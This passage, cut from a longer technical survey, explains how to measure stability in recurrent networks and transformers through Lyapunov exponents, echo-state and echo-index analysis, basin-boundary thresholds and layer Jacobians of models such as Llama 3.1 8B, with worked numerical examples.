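where κ is the largest acceptable ratio between the longest and shortest side of the box. With κ at one million, the two directions above need a decomposition every 12 steps. If the interval is too long, rounding errors flatten the lower end of the spectrum into a false plateau. In a trained network that Vogt and colleagues tested, the upper half hardly changed across the intervals they tried, so someone who needs only the first few exponents can save most of the decompositions.

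### Three steps with two units

Take the network

x₁(t+1) = tanh(0.7 x₁ + 0.4 x₂ + u), x₂(t+1) = tanh(0.2 x₁ + 0.5 x₂).

Without input, the state settles at zero, where both tanh curves have slope 1. The Jacobian there equals the weight matrix, which has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.3, so the exponents are −0.11 and −1.20.

Suppose the warm-up leaves the state at (0.5, 0.5) and the next three inputs are 0.5, −1 and 1. In the first step, the units receive totals of 1.05 and 0.35, where the activation function has slopes of 0.39 and 0.89. Multiplying each row of weights by its slope gives a Jacobian with rows (0.27, 0.16) and (0.18, 0.44). The Jacobian maps the first direction, (1, 0), to (0.27, 0.18), which has length 0.325. It maps the second, (0, 1), to (0.16, 0.44), which has length 0.287 after the part along (0.27, 0.18) is removed. The next step starts from these two new perpendicular directions.

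| Step | Input | Slopes | R₁₁ | R₂₂ | ln R₁₁ | ln R₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.39, 0.89 | 0.325 | 0.287 | −1.12 | −1.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.830 | 0.266 | −0.19 | −1.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.48, 0.99 | 0.565 | 0.227 | −0.57 | −1.48 |
| Average | | | | | −0.63 | −1.35 |

Three steps are far too few for a final value, but the input already has a visible effect. It pushes the first unit onto flatter parts of its activation curve, so a disturbance halves in about one step, compared with 6.6 steps in the idle network.

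Readers can also check the arithmetic in the table. When m equals N, the product of the diagonal entries at each step must equal the absolute value of the Jacobian's determinant. At the first step, both are 0.093.

### Cost and convergence

In a network of N units, moving m directions takes about N²m multiplications per step, and the decomposition takes on the order of Nm². For the full spectrum of a 512-unit network, m equals N, so each operation takes more than a hundred million multiplications per step. Vogt and colleagues computed the spectrum by evolving ten input sequences for 100 steps each. On both of their tasks, this took about 4% of the time needed to train the same network, provided that the program had an explicit formula for the Jacobian.

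The steps normally have to run one after another. Computing all the products in parallel and decomposing them afterwards fails because the directions collapse before the decomposition. *Generalized Orders of Magnitude for Scalable, Parallel, High-Dynamic-Range Computation* (2025) avoids this by resetting the directions during the parallel calculation. With enough processors, the running time then grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

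Estimating only the largest Lyapunov exponent takes much less computation. The tester tracks a single vector, so there is no need to keep several vectors from collapsing onto the same direction. At each step, the tester multiplies the vector by the Jacobian, records its length and rescales it to length one. This needs one Jacobian-vector product per step and no matrix decomposition. *Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) uses this version with a default of 500 steps.

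In some current models, testers can calculate part of the instability directly from the rule that updates the memory. State-space models use a linear rule, and Farid points out that designers set its eigenvalues to control memory and stability. If the rule is constant, its Lyapunov exponents are the logarithms of the eigenvalues' absolute values. If the rule changes with the input, the tester has to average over real text. If each memory value has its own factor a(t) and does not mix with the others, its exponent is the average of ln |a(t)|.

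The tester then needs to know whether the averages have settled. In the example from Vogt and colleagues, the exponents changed very little after 100 steps. That many steps is enough for a strongly stable network but may be too few for one near the edge of chaos. If ln R₁₁ varies by about 0.5 from step to step, and the steps are independent, the average over 100 steps has a typical error of 0.05. Averaging ten sequences lowers this to 0.016, which is still too large to distinguish an exponent of −0.01 from zero. Neighbouring steps are usually correlated, which makes the error larger.

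To guard against most misleading measurements, the tester can double the number of steps, switch to other input sequences, and start from other states and sets of directions. Engelken and colleagues ran such checks on random networks and also varied the numerical precision. The spectra they measured did not depend on the starting state but varied between networks drawn from the same random distribution. In a trained network, results that continue to depend on the starting state suggest that the network has several stable states.

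The warm-up should include the directions as well as the state. Randomly chosen directions take time to align with the ones they should track, and this affects the early stretching factors. The matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9) from the first section is an extreme case. If the first tracked direction starts at (0, 1), the average log stretching factor over ten steps is positive, although the exponent is −0.11.

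### Why the input belongs in the measurement

Testers have often measured recurrent networks without input because it is simpler, but Vogt and colleagues object that people don't use the networks this way. If the input distribution stays fixed, theory guarantees the same Lyapunov exponents for nearly every input sequence. A different distribution changes the Jacobians and so generally the exponents, which means that an exponent describes a network's behavior on a particular kind of input.

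Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2016), in *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, worked out how large the effect can be. They studied a large network of tanh units in continuous time,

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ) + ξᵢ(t),

where J is here the matrix of connection weights, not a Jacobian. The weights are random with mean zero and variance g²/N, and the input ξ is random noise with strength σ, independent for each unit. An idle network of this kind becomes chaotic when the coupling g exceeds 1. With noise of strength 0.35, it stays stable up to g = 1.48, and stronger noise moves the limit higher. Simulations of 5,000 units agreed closely with the theory.

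The input stabilises the network in two ways. Its fluctuations drive the units away from zero, where tanh is steepest, which lowers the average slope, as in the two-unit example. Schuecker and colleagues found that the lower slope explains only part of the shift. The input also makes the Jacobian change faster, so a disturbance no longer stays aligned with the directions that amplify it.

Two small matrices show how this second mechanism works. If diag(1.2, 0.5) is applied at every step, disturbances in the first coordinate grow at a rate of ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 per step. If it alternates with diag(0.5, 1.2), every step still has an eigenvalue of 1.2, but a disturbance in either coordinate is multiplied by 0.6 over two steps, so the exponent is about −0.26.

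A test of the Jacobian at single moments would therefore raise a false alarm. For these networks it predicts instability once g√⟨φ′(x)²⟩ exceeds 1, where φ′ is the slope of tanh and the brackets denote an average. Schuecker and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary for chaos but not sufficient. The transition itself comes at a larger g, where

g² ⟨tanh(x)²⟩ = ⟨x²⟩.

The left side is the variance of a typical unit's input from the rest of the network, and the right side is the variance of the unit's own state. An operator could estimate both from recorded activity without disturbing the network. The formula assumes a large network with independent random weights and noisy input, so it can only be a rough guide for a trained network. In comparable networks that update in discrete steps, the gap between the two conditions disappears, and only the effect on the slopes remains.

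A network can therefore lose stability when its input weakens. With g = 1.3 and the same weights, the network above is stable under noise of strength 0.35 but chaotic without input. A recurrent network that processes speech or sensor signals could become chaotic during a pause or a sensor failure, so its exponents should be measured on the weakest input it will receive as well as on typical input. Engelken and colleagues simulated 1,000 units and found that the largest exponent fell steadily as the input grew stronger, until no exponent was positive.

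Input does not stabilise every network. The theory concerns units that rest where their activation curve is steepest. Without input, the unit x(t+1) = tanh(1.5x + 1 + u) rests on a flat part of the curve and has an exponent of −3.2. A constant input of −1 cancels the bias and moves the unit to a steeper part, raising the exponent to −0.9.

The thresholds also apply only to large networks. For a small network, the weight scale alone is a poor predictor of stability. Engelken and colleagues searched for the onset of chaos in a hundred idle random networks of each size. The median critical coupling was about 1.1 for 10,000 units but about 4 for 50 units, and many of the smallest networks never became chaotic.

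### Two copies on the same input

Another way to estimate the largest Lyapunov exponent takes less computation because it needs no Jacobians. The tester runs two copies of the network from different starting states, feeds both the same input, and records the distance between their states. If the exponent is negative and the copies start close enough together, the distance shrinks roughly exponentially, and the slope of its natural logarithm against time estimates the exponent. For example, a fall from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ over 100 steps gives ln(10⁻⁴)/100 ≈ −0.09. Each step takes two forward passes. The software must let the tester set the internal state, or at least give the two copies different input histories.

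In *Dynamics and Information Import in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Metzner and Krauss (2022) used the test to confirm that irregular activity was chaotic. They ran an idle network of 100 units twice, changing the starting activity of one unit by 0.1 in the second run. After about 30 steps, the two runs differed drastically across the whole network.

The slope is informative only over a limited range. In a chaotic network, the distance stops growing once it is as large as the normal spread of the states, and a fit that includes this part gives a value too close to zero. In a stable network, the distance eventually reaches the noise floor, and the two copies may become identical. If they run the same calculations on the same hardware, they will then stay identical, even if later input would have driven two slightly different states apart. Adding a small new disturbance at intervals avoids this.

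The property that the test looks for is known as the echo state property in research on echo state networks, whose recurrent weights stay random while training adjusts only the output weights. A network has this property if its current state depends only on its input history and not on its initial state. Formally, any two state sequences compatible with the same infinitely long input history must have the same current state. *Echo State Networks* (2019) proves a version of this property for tanh networks whose recurrent weight matrix has a spectral norm below one. It also gives a looser rule, based on experiments, that all eigenvalues of the matrix should lie inside the unit circle.

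The looser rule can fail when the network receives a constant input. For example, a network of two tanh units whose recurrent weight matrix has rows (1.5, −2) and (1, −1) has two eigenvalues of absolute value 0.71, and its state returns to zero without input. If the first unit receives a constant input of 2 and the second receives 10, the second unit stays at almost exactly 1. Its effect on the first unit cancels the first unit's input, so the first unit follows x(t+1) = tanh(1.5x(t)). The first unit settles at 0.86 or −0.86, depending on the sign of its starting value, and keeps that sign for as long as the input lasts.

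The largest Lyapunov exponent at either resting point is −0.93, compared with −0.35 when the network is idle. By that measure the input made the network more stable, but it also destroyed the echo state property, because the state the network settles into now depends on where it starts. Two copies whose first units start at 0.1 and 0.5 converge, but two that start at 0.1 and −0.1 end up 1.7 apart.

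Convergence from one pair of starting states is weak evidence that a network forgets its starting state, because the test covers only one input and two starts, and the speed of convergence may not be typical. Proving state forgetting, as defined in *Echoes of the Past* (2025), requires showing that the states converge for every admissible input and every pair of starting states. Input forgetting is a weaker property that requires this only for starting states that some past input could have produced. Both properties also have uniform versions, in which a single limit on how slowly the states converge holds for all cases.

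A better test uses many pairs of copies, with starting states that can occur in use. To produce these states, the two copies in each pair first run on different recorded inputs, and then both switch to the same input. This also tests whether the network forgets old input, which *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) calls the fading memory property. The number of pairs that fail to converge within a fixed time is useful to report.

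A guarantee of stability usually has to come from the network's design. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) lists methods that limit the weights of echo state networks and two common types of gated network so that the effect of the starting state provably fades. Without this stability, a network may have no Lipschitz bound that holds for sequences of every length.

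### Spectra of trained networks

Vogt and colleagues measured exponents in long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which use gates to control how long they keep stored values. One group of networks, with 512 units each, learned to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace*. The researchers analyzed 60 random combinations of learning rate and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Another group, with 256 units each, predicted body movements from 20 motion-capture signals. For this group, the researchers compared 30 scales of the initial weights.

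The spectrum of the text networks changed most in the first few passes through the training data and soon came close to its final shape. The average of all exponents settled early, but the largest exponent took considerably longer, so someone measuring stability during training should not assume that the largest exponent is final once the overall shape has stopped changing. In the trained networks, both the average and the largest exponent were related to prediction error, though which mattered more depended on the task.

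The measurements leave out part of the LSTM's memory. Besides its visible state h, an LSTM carries a cell value c for each unit, which it updates as

c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + new input,

where f(t) lies between 0 and 1. Vogt and colleagues computed the Jacobian of h alone, so it omits disturbances that travel from one step to the next through c. They acknowledge that the full system has another N exponents. A unit with f = 0.99 can hold a disturbance in its cell for about a hundred steps, so the missing exponents may include the ones nearest zero. For a stability check it is safer to treat h and c together as the state.

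Engelken and colleagues compared the Lyapunov exponents of networks trained by three methods. They trained networks of 500 tanh units to respond to an input pulse with an oscillation of changing frequency. All started with random weights at g = 1.5, where a network without input is normally chaotic. Backpropagation through time adjusted all the recurrent weights by following the gradient of the error. FORCE only added a rank-one matrix to the random weights. Full-FORCE adjusted all the recurrent weights so that each unit matched its counterpart in a teacher network. They averaged the exponents over ten networks per method, simulating each network for 10,000 time constants.

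Full-FORCE produced the most negative largest exponent, and its remaining exponents fell more quickly towards −1 per time constant, the rate at which an unconnected unit's activity decays. Networks trained on the same task can therefore differ in how fast they recover from a small disturbance, and comparing their outputs would not reveal this. The difference in the largest exponent may be modest, since Vogt and colleagues describe the full-FORCE spectrum from this comparison as having a similar maximum and mean but much less spread. The experiment covered only one task, and a negative exponent does not guarantee recovery from larger disturbances when a network has several stable states, as Engelken and colleagues often found in trained networks.

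A simpler experiment of theirs shows that a Lyapunov exponent of zero can be harmless. A 200-unit network that began in a chaotic state learned with FORCE to produce a steady sine wave without input, and its largest exponent was then zero. If a disturbance shifts the oscillation slightly forward in time, the shift neither grows nor fades, because the network continues with a different phase. Every continuous-time network that oscillates steadily on its own has one such exponent. In that case, the second-largest exponent shows how stable the oscillation is.

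### Weights with heavy tails

Most theory of this kind assumes weights drawn from a bell curve, in which very large values are extremely rare. In *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025) replaced the bell curve with heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few weights are far larger than the rest. They did this because measured connection strengths in the brain also show heavy tails. A parameter α sets how common the large weights are. The bell curve has α = 2, and smaller values give heavier tails.

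One study simulated untrained tanh networks of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 units for 3,000 steps and computed the Lyapunov exponents from the last 100. With Gaussian weights, the largest exponent rose steeply through zero as the weights increased in scale. With heavier-tailed weights, it rose more slowly and stayed near zero over a wider range of scales, so the same error in the weight scale affects these networks' stability less. The pattern held with weak random input, with averaging over 150 steps, and with runs of 4,000 steps.

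Earlier theory for infinitely large networks had predicted that networks with heavy-tailed weights are always chaotic. Xie and colleagues found that finite networks have a stable range, and derived that the critical weight scale falls in proportion to 1/(ln N)^(1/α) as the number of units N grows. For α = 1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 units lowers this scale by about a quarter, while with Gaussian weights it hardly changes. The critical scale also varied noticeably from one random network to the next. At α = 0.5 there seemed to be no transition to chaos, because as the weights grew, the largest Lyapunov exponent approached zero and then fell again.

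The wider stable range comes at a price, which only the full spectrum reveals. Near the transition, heavy-tailed networks had fewer exponents close to zero, so they had fewer directions in which to hold information for a long time. Their Lyapunov dimension was lower too. This number estimates how many dimensions the activity occupies and is defined as

D = k + (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / |λₖ₊₁|,

where k is the largest number of leading exponents whose sum is not negative. Exponents of 0.2, 0 and −0.5, for instance, give D = 2 + 0.2/0.5 = 2.4. Two networks can therefore have the same largest exponent while one has many slowly fading directions and the other only a few. Xie and colleagues did not train their networks, so it remains open whether training would preserve the wider range or the smaller number of slow directions.

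## Finding the size of disturbance that flips a network between stable states

A network with several stable states can fail to recover from a large disturbance even when its Lyapunov exponent is negative. Each stable state has a basin of attraction, the set of starting states that settle there. In a network that stores information, a disturbance that pushes the state into another basin replaces the stored value with a wrong one that is just as stable.

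### One unit with two stable states

The smallest example is the two-state tanh unit from the previous section, now with an input u(t),

x(t+1) = tanh(1.5 x(t) + u(t)).

Without input, the network has two stable states, x = 0.86 and x = −0.86, each with an exponent of −0.93. The boundary between their basins is the unstable fixed point at x = 0.

Suppose the unit rests at 0.86 and receives one negative pulse, u. Its next state is tanh(1.29 + u), which is below zero only if the pulse exceeds 1.29 in size. A pulse of −1.2 leaves the state at 0.09, and it then climbs back to 0.86. A pulse of −1.4 leaves the state at −0.11, and it then falls to −0.86.

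A constant input can do the same with far less strength, because it moves the stable state and the basin boundary towards each other. For a unit with recurrent weight m above 1, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, derive the input at which the two meet and disappear:

w = m s − artanh(s), where s = √((m − 1)/m).

For m = 1.5 this gives 0.21. Under any constant input below −0.21, the upper state no longer exists.

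| Constant input | Upper stable state | Basin boundary | Distance between them | Extra pulse that flips the state | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.859 | 0 | 0.859 | −1.29 | −0.93 |
| −0.1 | 0.801 | 0.206 | 0.595 | −0.89 | −0.62 |
| −0.2 | 0.649 | 0.496 | 0.153 | −0.23 | −0.14 |

Whether an input flips the unit depends on its duration as well as its strength. An input of −0.25, about a fifth of the critical pulse, flips the unit if it lasts 16 steps. If the input stops after 15 steps, the state is still just above zero and recovers.

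In the table, the exponent approaches zero as the basin boundary gets closer, so it gives some warning. For other units, it gives much less warning. The unit x(t+1) = tanh(10x(t) − 7.25) has a stable state at 0.99 with an exponent of about −1.6, but its basin boundary is only 0.14 away. Its exponent suggests that it is far more stable than the unit in the last row of the table, but a slightly smaller disturbance of the state is enough to flip it.

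Designers can make this distance as small as they like. Ashwin and Postlethwaite (2020), in *Excitable Networks for Finite State Computation with Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, adjust both the weights and the activation function to construct networks that switch between chosen states in response to arbitrarily small disturbances. Fadera and Ashwin (2024), in *Arbitrary sensitive transitions in recurrent neural networks*, prove that adjusting the weights alone is enough. When the distance reaches zero, the network can switch without any disturbance.

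### Mapping the switches in a trained network

The excitability threshold extends this distance to networks with many units. For two stable states p and q, it is the distance from p to the nearest point in the basin of q. In the one-unit example without input, the threshold is 0.86, and moving the state that far takes the input pulse of 1.29.

Ceni and colleagues draw the stable states as the nodes of a graph, with an arrow for each switch that a disturbance of a given size can trigger. They call the corresponding structure in the state space an excitable network attractor.

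To build the graph, they begin with the fixed points of the network without input. If F(x) is the next state after x, they minimise

q(x) = ½ ‖F(x) − x‖²,

which is zero only at a fixed point. The search starts from many states sampled while the network performs its task, and a clustering step merges solutions that differ only by numerical error. The eigenvalues of the state Jacobian then separate stable fixed points from unstable ones.

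A minimum of q above zero is only a place where the state moves slowly. Under an input of −0.25, the one-unit network has such a minimum near 0.61, with q = 0.0004, but no longer has a fixed point there. A search with too loose a tolerance would wrongly return this point as a stable state.

The next step is to find the directions in which the input can push the state. The plain threshold covers every direction, including many in which no input pushes it. Ceni and colleagues therefore define an input-driven threshold, which counts only states that the task's inputs can reach from p and so is never smaller than the plain one. To estimate it, they record how each input pulse moves the state from near p, then use principal component analysis to find the few directions that account for most of this movement.

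They then lay a grid of points around p in those directions and run the network without input from each point until it settles. The distance to the nearest grid point that ends at q estimates the threshold δ. They also record ν, the share of all escaping grid points that end at q, and combine the two into the effective excitability,

β = ν / δ.

A high β means that the other basin is close, or takes up much of the space that the input can reach, or both.

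The grid can miss a thin part of a basin that lies closer than any of the grid's points. The estimated threshold is then too high, which makes the network look more robust than it is. The graph also covers only single pulses. In the one-unit example, a single pulse of −1 never flips the state, but two in a row do.

### The two-bit flip-flop

Ceni and colleagues tested the method on a memory task. Two input channels are silent except for occasional pulses of +1 or −1. The network has to output the latest pulse on each channel, so it needs four stable states. A correct switch changes only one output, so a jump that changes both is always an error.

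They first checked the method on small networks they had designed by hand. In a four-unit network, all the correct switches had a threshold of about 0.83 and the wrong ones about 1.19. In a two-unit network, the threshold was 0.49 for moving from a state with unequal outputs to one with equal outputs, but 1.39 for moving back. A single stability figure for the whole network would hide this asymmetry.

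The trained networks were echo state networks with 500 units. In one of them, the fixed points lay almost exactly in a plane, and the state stayed close to that plane most of the time. The input pulses pushed the state out of the plane, and the switches took place in a three-dimensional space around each stable state. A monitor that kept only the two main directions of activity would therefore miss much of what happens during a switch.

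The graph also showed the cause of an error in a network whose mean squared error was only about 0.001. Training had created two superfluous stable states. One gave the output (−0.84, −0.40) instead of the correct (−1, −1), and the graph showed that a small disturbance could move the network into it from the correct state. The network made this switch around step 13,200 of the test, and its output was visibly wrong. Such errors are hard to spot in an average because the superfluous states otherwise behaved much like the correct ones, and the network could easily switch back.

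Two networks with nearly the same training error, about 0.0001, differed in their robustness to noise. Both ran on the same 100,000 inputs with noise added to every unit. One broke down at a noise standard deviation of 0.08, and the other at 0.14. The weaker network's graph had two arrows for wrong switches, and the effective excitability of its correct switches was uneven. The other network's graph had no arrows for wrong switches, and the effective excitability of its correct switches was even.

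This result supports using the graph to choose between equally accurate networks, but it comes from one pair that the researchers selected. The graph did not predict the noise level at which either network would fail. One also cannot compare that level directly with a threshold, because noise of 0.08 in each of 500 units adds up to a typical length of 1.8, most of it in directions that do not lead to another basin.

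### Counting the responses to one input stream

The graph relies on fixed points that stay in place between pulses. Under continuous input the stable states move, so a tester can instead count the different paths the network could follow. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) defines the echo index as the number of distinct stable responses to one input stream. Together these responses must attract almost every starting state, and they must always stay at least some fixed distance apart. An index of one is nearly the same as the echo state property, except that it ignores a set of starting states with zero probability.

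One of their examples uses a slower version of the tanh unit above, which at each step moves a quarter of the way from its current value to tanh(1.5x + u). This doesn't change the fixed points, so the limit of 0.21 still applies. The input is always 0.15 or −0.15, and they prove that two stable responses exist for every possible sequence of these two values. In a simulation, two starting states only 10⁻¹¹ apart stayed practically together for about 230 steps before separating towards different responses. Someone who compared two copies of the unit for 200 steps would have concluded that they converge.

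The index can change while the weights stay fixed. For the unit tanh(1.01x + wu), with u random between −1 and 1, the limit on the input is about 0.0007. In simulation, the unit had two responses at w = 0.0006 and kept the sign of its starting state. At w = 0.01 it had one response, which kept jumping between values near the two former states. At w = 0.05 the single response fluctuated around zero.

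Ceni and colleagues prove that when inputs are small enough, a network keeps the separate responses that arise from the stable states it has without input. Large enough inputs generally leave only one response. The stabilising effect of input described in the previous section therefore harms a network that is supposed to keep a memory.

The right index depends on the task. In another experiment, a 500-unit network had to relay one of two signals, depending on whether the last control pulse meant "on" or "off". Started from 100 random states, it settled into two responses, as the task requires. A forecasting network that should depend only on its recent input needs an index of one, and a second response would point to faulty training.

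*Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (Ashwin and Ceni, 2023) estimates the echo index by starting a network from 50 different states, running all the copies on the same input, and counting the clusters of final states. The test network had two units, and its input switched between two values, one of which allowed only one stable state. About 30 consecutive repetitions of that value were enough to merge two responses into one.

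Short runs overestimated the index because the copies had not had time to merge or the decisive sequence of repetitions had not yet occurred. After 100 steps the copies had not settled into clear groups, and after 1,000 some results were still wrong. A clear boundary between one and two responses appeared at 2,000 steps.

Testing each input value separately is also not enough, so the test input should reproduce the order and timing of real input as well as its range. In an artificial example by Ashwin and Ceni, two update rules each have a single stable state but produce infinitely many stable responses when they alternate.

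### Larger networks

The size of the grid is the main obstacle to applying the threshold method to larger problems. With 12 points per direction, the three directions of the trained flip-flop networks required 1,728 runs for each stable state. Ten directions would require 62 billion. Even the three-dimensional grid was coarse, with sides of length 18 and points about 1.6 apart. The number of units matters less than the number of directions in which the input moves the state, so a large network with a simple task may be easier to examine than a small one with varied input.

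Two methods from 2025 look for the basin boundary without a grid. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, train a second neural network to compute a function ψ that is zero on the boundary. They require ψ to grow at a fixed rate as the state moves,

ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0)) e^(λt), with λ > 0.

A state on the boundary never reaches either stable state, so ψ stays at zero there, while it grows without limit on both sides. For the system dx/dt = x − x³, which has stable states at 1 and −1, a solution with λ = 1 is ψ = x/√|1 − x²|, which is zero only at the boundary, x = 0. Once training has produced ψ, an optimiser searches for the point nearest the current state where ψ is zero.

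The researchers applied this to a 64-unit network that stores one bit. The disturbance they found was smaller than the one needed along the straight line to the other stable state, and smaller than those along many random curves between the two states. In a three-unit network that stores two bits, a disturbance of the same size flipped the state when they used ψ to choose its direction, but not when they aimed it directly at the target state. Testing a network with disturbances aimed directly at another stable state can therefore overestimate its robustness.

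A small error in ψ does not guarantee a small error in the boundary. The method also needs the network's update rule across the whole state space, and some valid solutions for ψ are useless because they are zero throughout a basin or follow only one of several boundaries. To avoid such solutions, Dabholkar and Barak add a training penalty and combine several functions. A tester can check any single result by starting the network just beyond the predicted boundary and seeing where it settles.

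Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, compute the boundary piece by piece for networks with ReLU units. Such a network follows a linear rule as long as the same units are active, so near an unstable fixed point on the boundary, the eigenvectors with eigenvalues inside the unit circle give the boundary's exact position. The algorithm samples points on this piece, runs the network backwards to find the neighbouring regions that the boundary enters, and fits the next piece there.

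According to Eisenmann and colleagues, earlier methods for tracing such boundaries work only up to about five dimensions. Their method starts with a fixed-point search called SCYFI, which often needs computation that grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. Tracing the boundary can still take a lot of computation, since a standard network of this type with M units has 2^M linear regions, or about a million for 20 units. The algorithm also assumes that every state has exactly one predecessor, which is reasonable for networks that imitate a physical process but not for every trained network.

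If a network is too large for any of these methods, a tester can still measure its response to the disturbances expected in use. The tester picks one kind of disturbance, such as a sensor pulse, finds one size that flips the state and one that does not, and keeps halving the interval between them. Starting from 0 and 2, ten runs locate the critical pulse of the tanh unit to within 0.002. The result holds only for that kind of disturbance, starting state and duration. The search can also miss a separate range of smaller sizes that flip the state, so the tester should first try a few sizes spread across the whole interval.

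## Measuring perturbation growth through the layers of a language model

The recurrent networks in the last two sections apply the same rule at every time step. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, applies a different rule at each of a fixed number of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ)).

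In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 layers. If we treat the layer number ℓ as time, each layer's Jacobian carries a perturbation through that layer, and the product of the Jacobians carries it through all 32. Because the number of layers is fixed, only finite-time Lyapunov exponents exist.

### The parts of a layer's Jacobian

A layer has two blocks. The attention block lets each token draw on earlier ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes every token separately. Each block reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the original, so the layer's Jacobian is

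J = (I + J_mlp N₂)(I + J_att N₁),

where N₁ and N₂ are the Jacobians of the two normalizations. The identity matrix I comes from the skip connection, the path on which the stream bypasses the block unchanged.

The usual normalization, RMSNorm, divides x by the typical size of its coordinates, S = ‖x‖/√D, where D is the number of coordinates. Leaving aside a learned scaling factor for each coordinate, its Jacobian is

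N = (1/S)(I − x xᵀ/‖x‖²).

The bracket removes the radial part of a disturbance, the part along x, because making x longer does not change its normalized copy. The factor 1/S shrinks the rest if S is above one and enlarges it if S is below one.

For the state x = (3, 4), S is 3.5. If a disturbance of length 0.1 points along x, the block's output does not change, and the skip connection carries the disturbance on at its old size. If the disturbance is at right angles to x, normalization shrinks it to 0.028, and a block that multiplies this by 10 adds 0.28 to the stream. The disturbance then grows to 0.38 if the block writes in the same direction. If the block writes in the opposite direction, the disturbance grows only to 0.18 and its sign flips. With a state ten times as long, the block would add 0.028.

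Normalization limits growth only while the state is large. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, rescaled the state of a small transformer block and found that the spectral norm of the block's Jacobian ranged from 0.24 to 981. The norm was roughly inversely proportional to the smallest spread of any token's coordinates, so that spread is useful to monitor.

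Attention uses the softmax function to turn scores z into weights a that add up to one, aᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ). The softmax Jacobian is

diag(a) − a aᵀ.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax Jacobian multiplies the size of a change in the scores by at most 1/2. No lower limit holds, because two tokens with equal weights of 0.5 reach this one. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* gives a sharper bound, 2a₁(1 − a₁), where a₁ is the largest weight. At a₁ = 0.99 the bound is about 0.02, so when one token has nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores barely change the weights.

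The attention block as a whole can still stretch a disturbance. Let X hold the normalized states of all tokens, one per row, let A hold the attention weights, and let W combine the block's value and output weights. A disturbance δX then changes the output of one attention head by

(δA) X W + A (δX) W.

The softmax bound limits only how strongly δA depends on the scores. The scores are products of two token states and a weight matrix, so large weights can make them very sensitive to changes in those states. In the other term, A averages over tokens. This can copy a disturbance to many tokens, though it cannot enlarge it at any one of them. If a hundred tokens attend only to the same disturbed token, they all receive its disturbance, and the total length of the disturbance grows tenfold.

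In many current models, the MLP multiplies two functions of its input,

MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x),

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. By the product rule, the response of each factor is multiplied by the current size of the other, so strongly active units also respond strongly. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured the parts separately in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that the Jacobians of attention and of the MLP had spectral norms above one at every layer.

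### Exact Jacobians of three models

Fernando and Guitchounts computed layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia samples. As described in the first section, Llama's layers become less non-normal with depth. The researchers also measured self-alignment, the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. Self-alignment is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29.

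Fernando and Guitchounts describe the early layers as dominated by rotation and the late ones as nearly symmetric. "Rotation" here means that a disturbance changes direction as it passes through the layer. A true rotation would also preserve the disturbance's length, but Llama's early layers stretch some directions about a million times as much as others. This ratio falls to between a hundred and a thousand in the middle layers and rises again towards the end.

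About 98% of the eigenvalues in all three models are complex, which the paper also interprets as rotation. That figure alone is weak evidence of anything learned, because a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers would have about 99% complex eigenvalues.

The near-symmetry of the late layers comes largely from the skip connection. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity from each Jacobian, the self-alignment of the remainder stayed below about 0.20 at every depth, but its size relative to the full Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52. Late blocks still send disturbances in new directions, but they contribute less relative to the signal that the skip connection carries forward unchanged.

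To follow a disturbance through several layers, they multiplied the Jacobians and computed the effective rank of the product, which estimates how many directions carry the response. With singular values σᵢ and shares pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ², it is

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. The digit classifier from the second section has one singular value of 8 and nine of 1. Its effective rank is only 1.9, because the square of the largest singular value accounts for 88% of the sum of squares.

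The effective rank was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone, 6.7 for all 32 of its layers together, and 5.9 for all 42 of Gemma's. The calculation for Llama kept only the 512 largest singular values, so its result could not exceed 512. The 436 is close enough to this limit that it may be too low, but the 6.7 is far below it.

Training produces much of this narrowing. In OLMo, the effective rank of the full stack was about 326 before training and about 42 afterwards. These values differ by a factor of about eight, although Fernando and Guitchounts call the change a drop of two orders of magnitude. The ceiling of 512 applies here too, so the untrained value may be higher and the effect of training larger.

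They then used the scaling test from the first section to find out whether the narrowing depends on non-normality. The test starts from the Schur decomposition of each Jacobian,

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*,

where Q is a unitary matrix, Q* is its conjugate transpose, Λ contains the eigenvalues, and N (here not a normalization) contains the non-normal part above the diagonal. The test multiplies N by a number c and leaves Λ unchanged.

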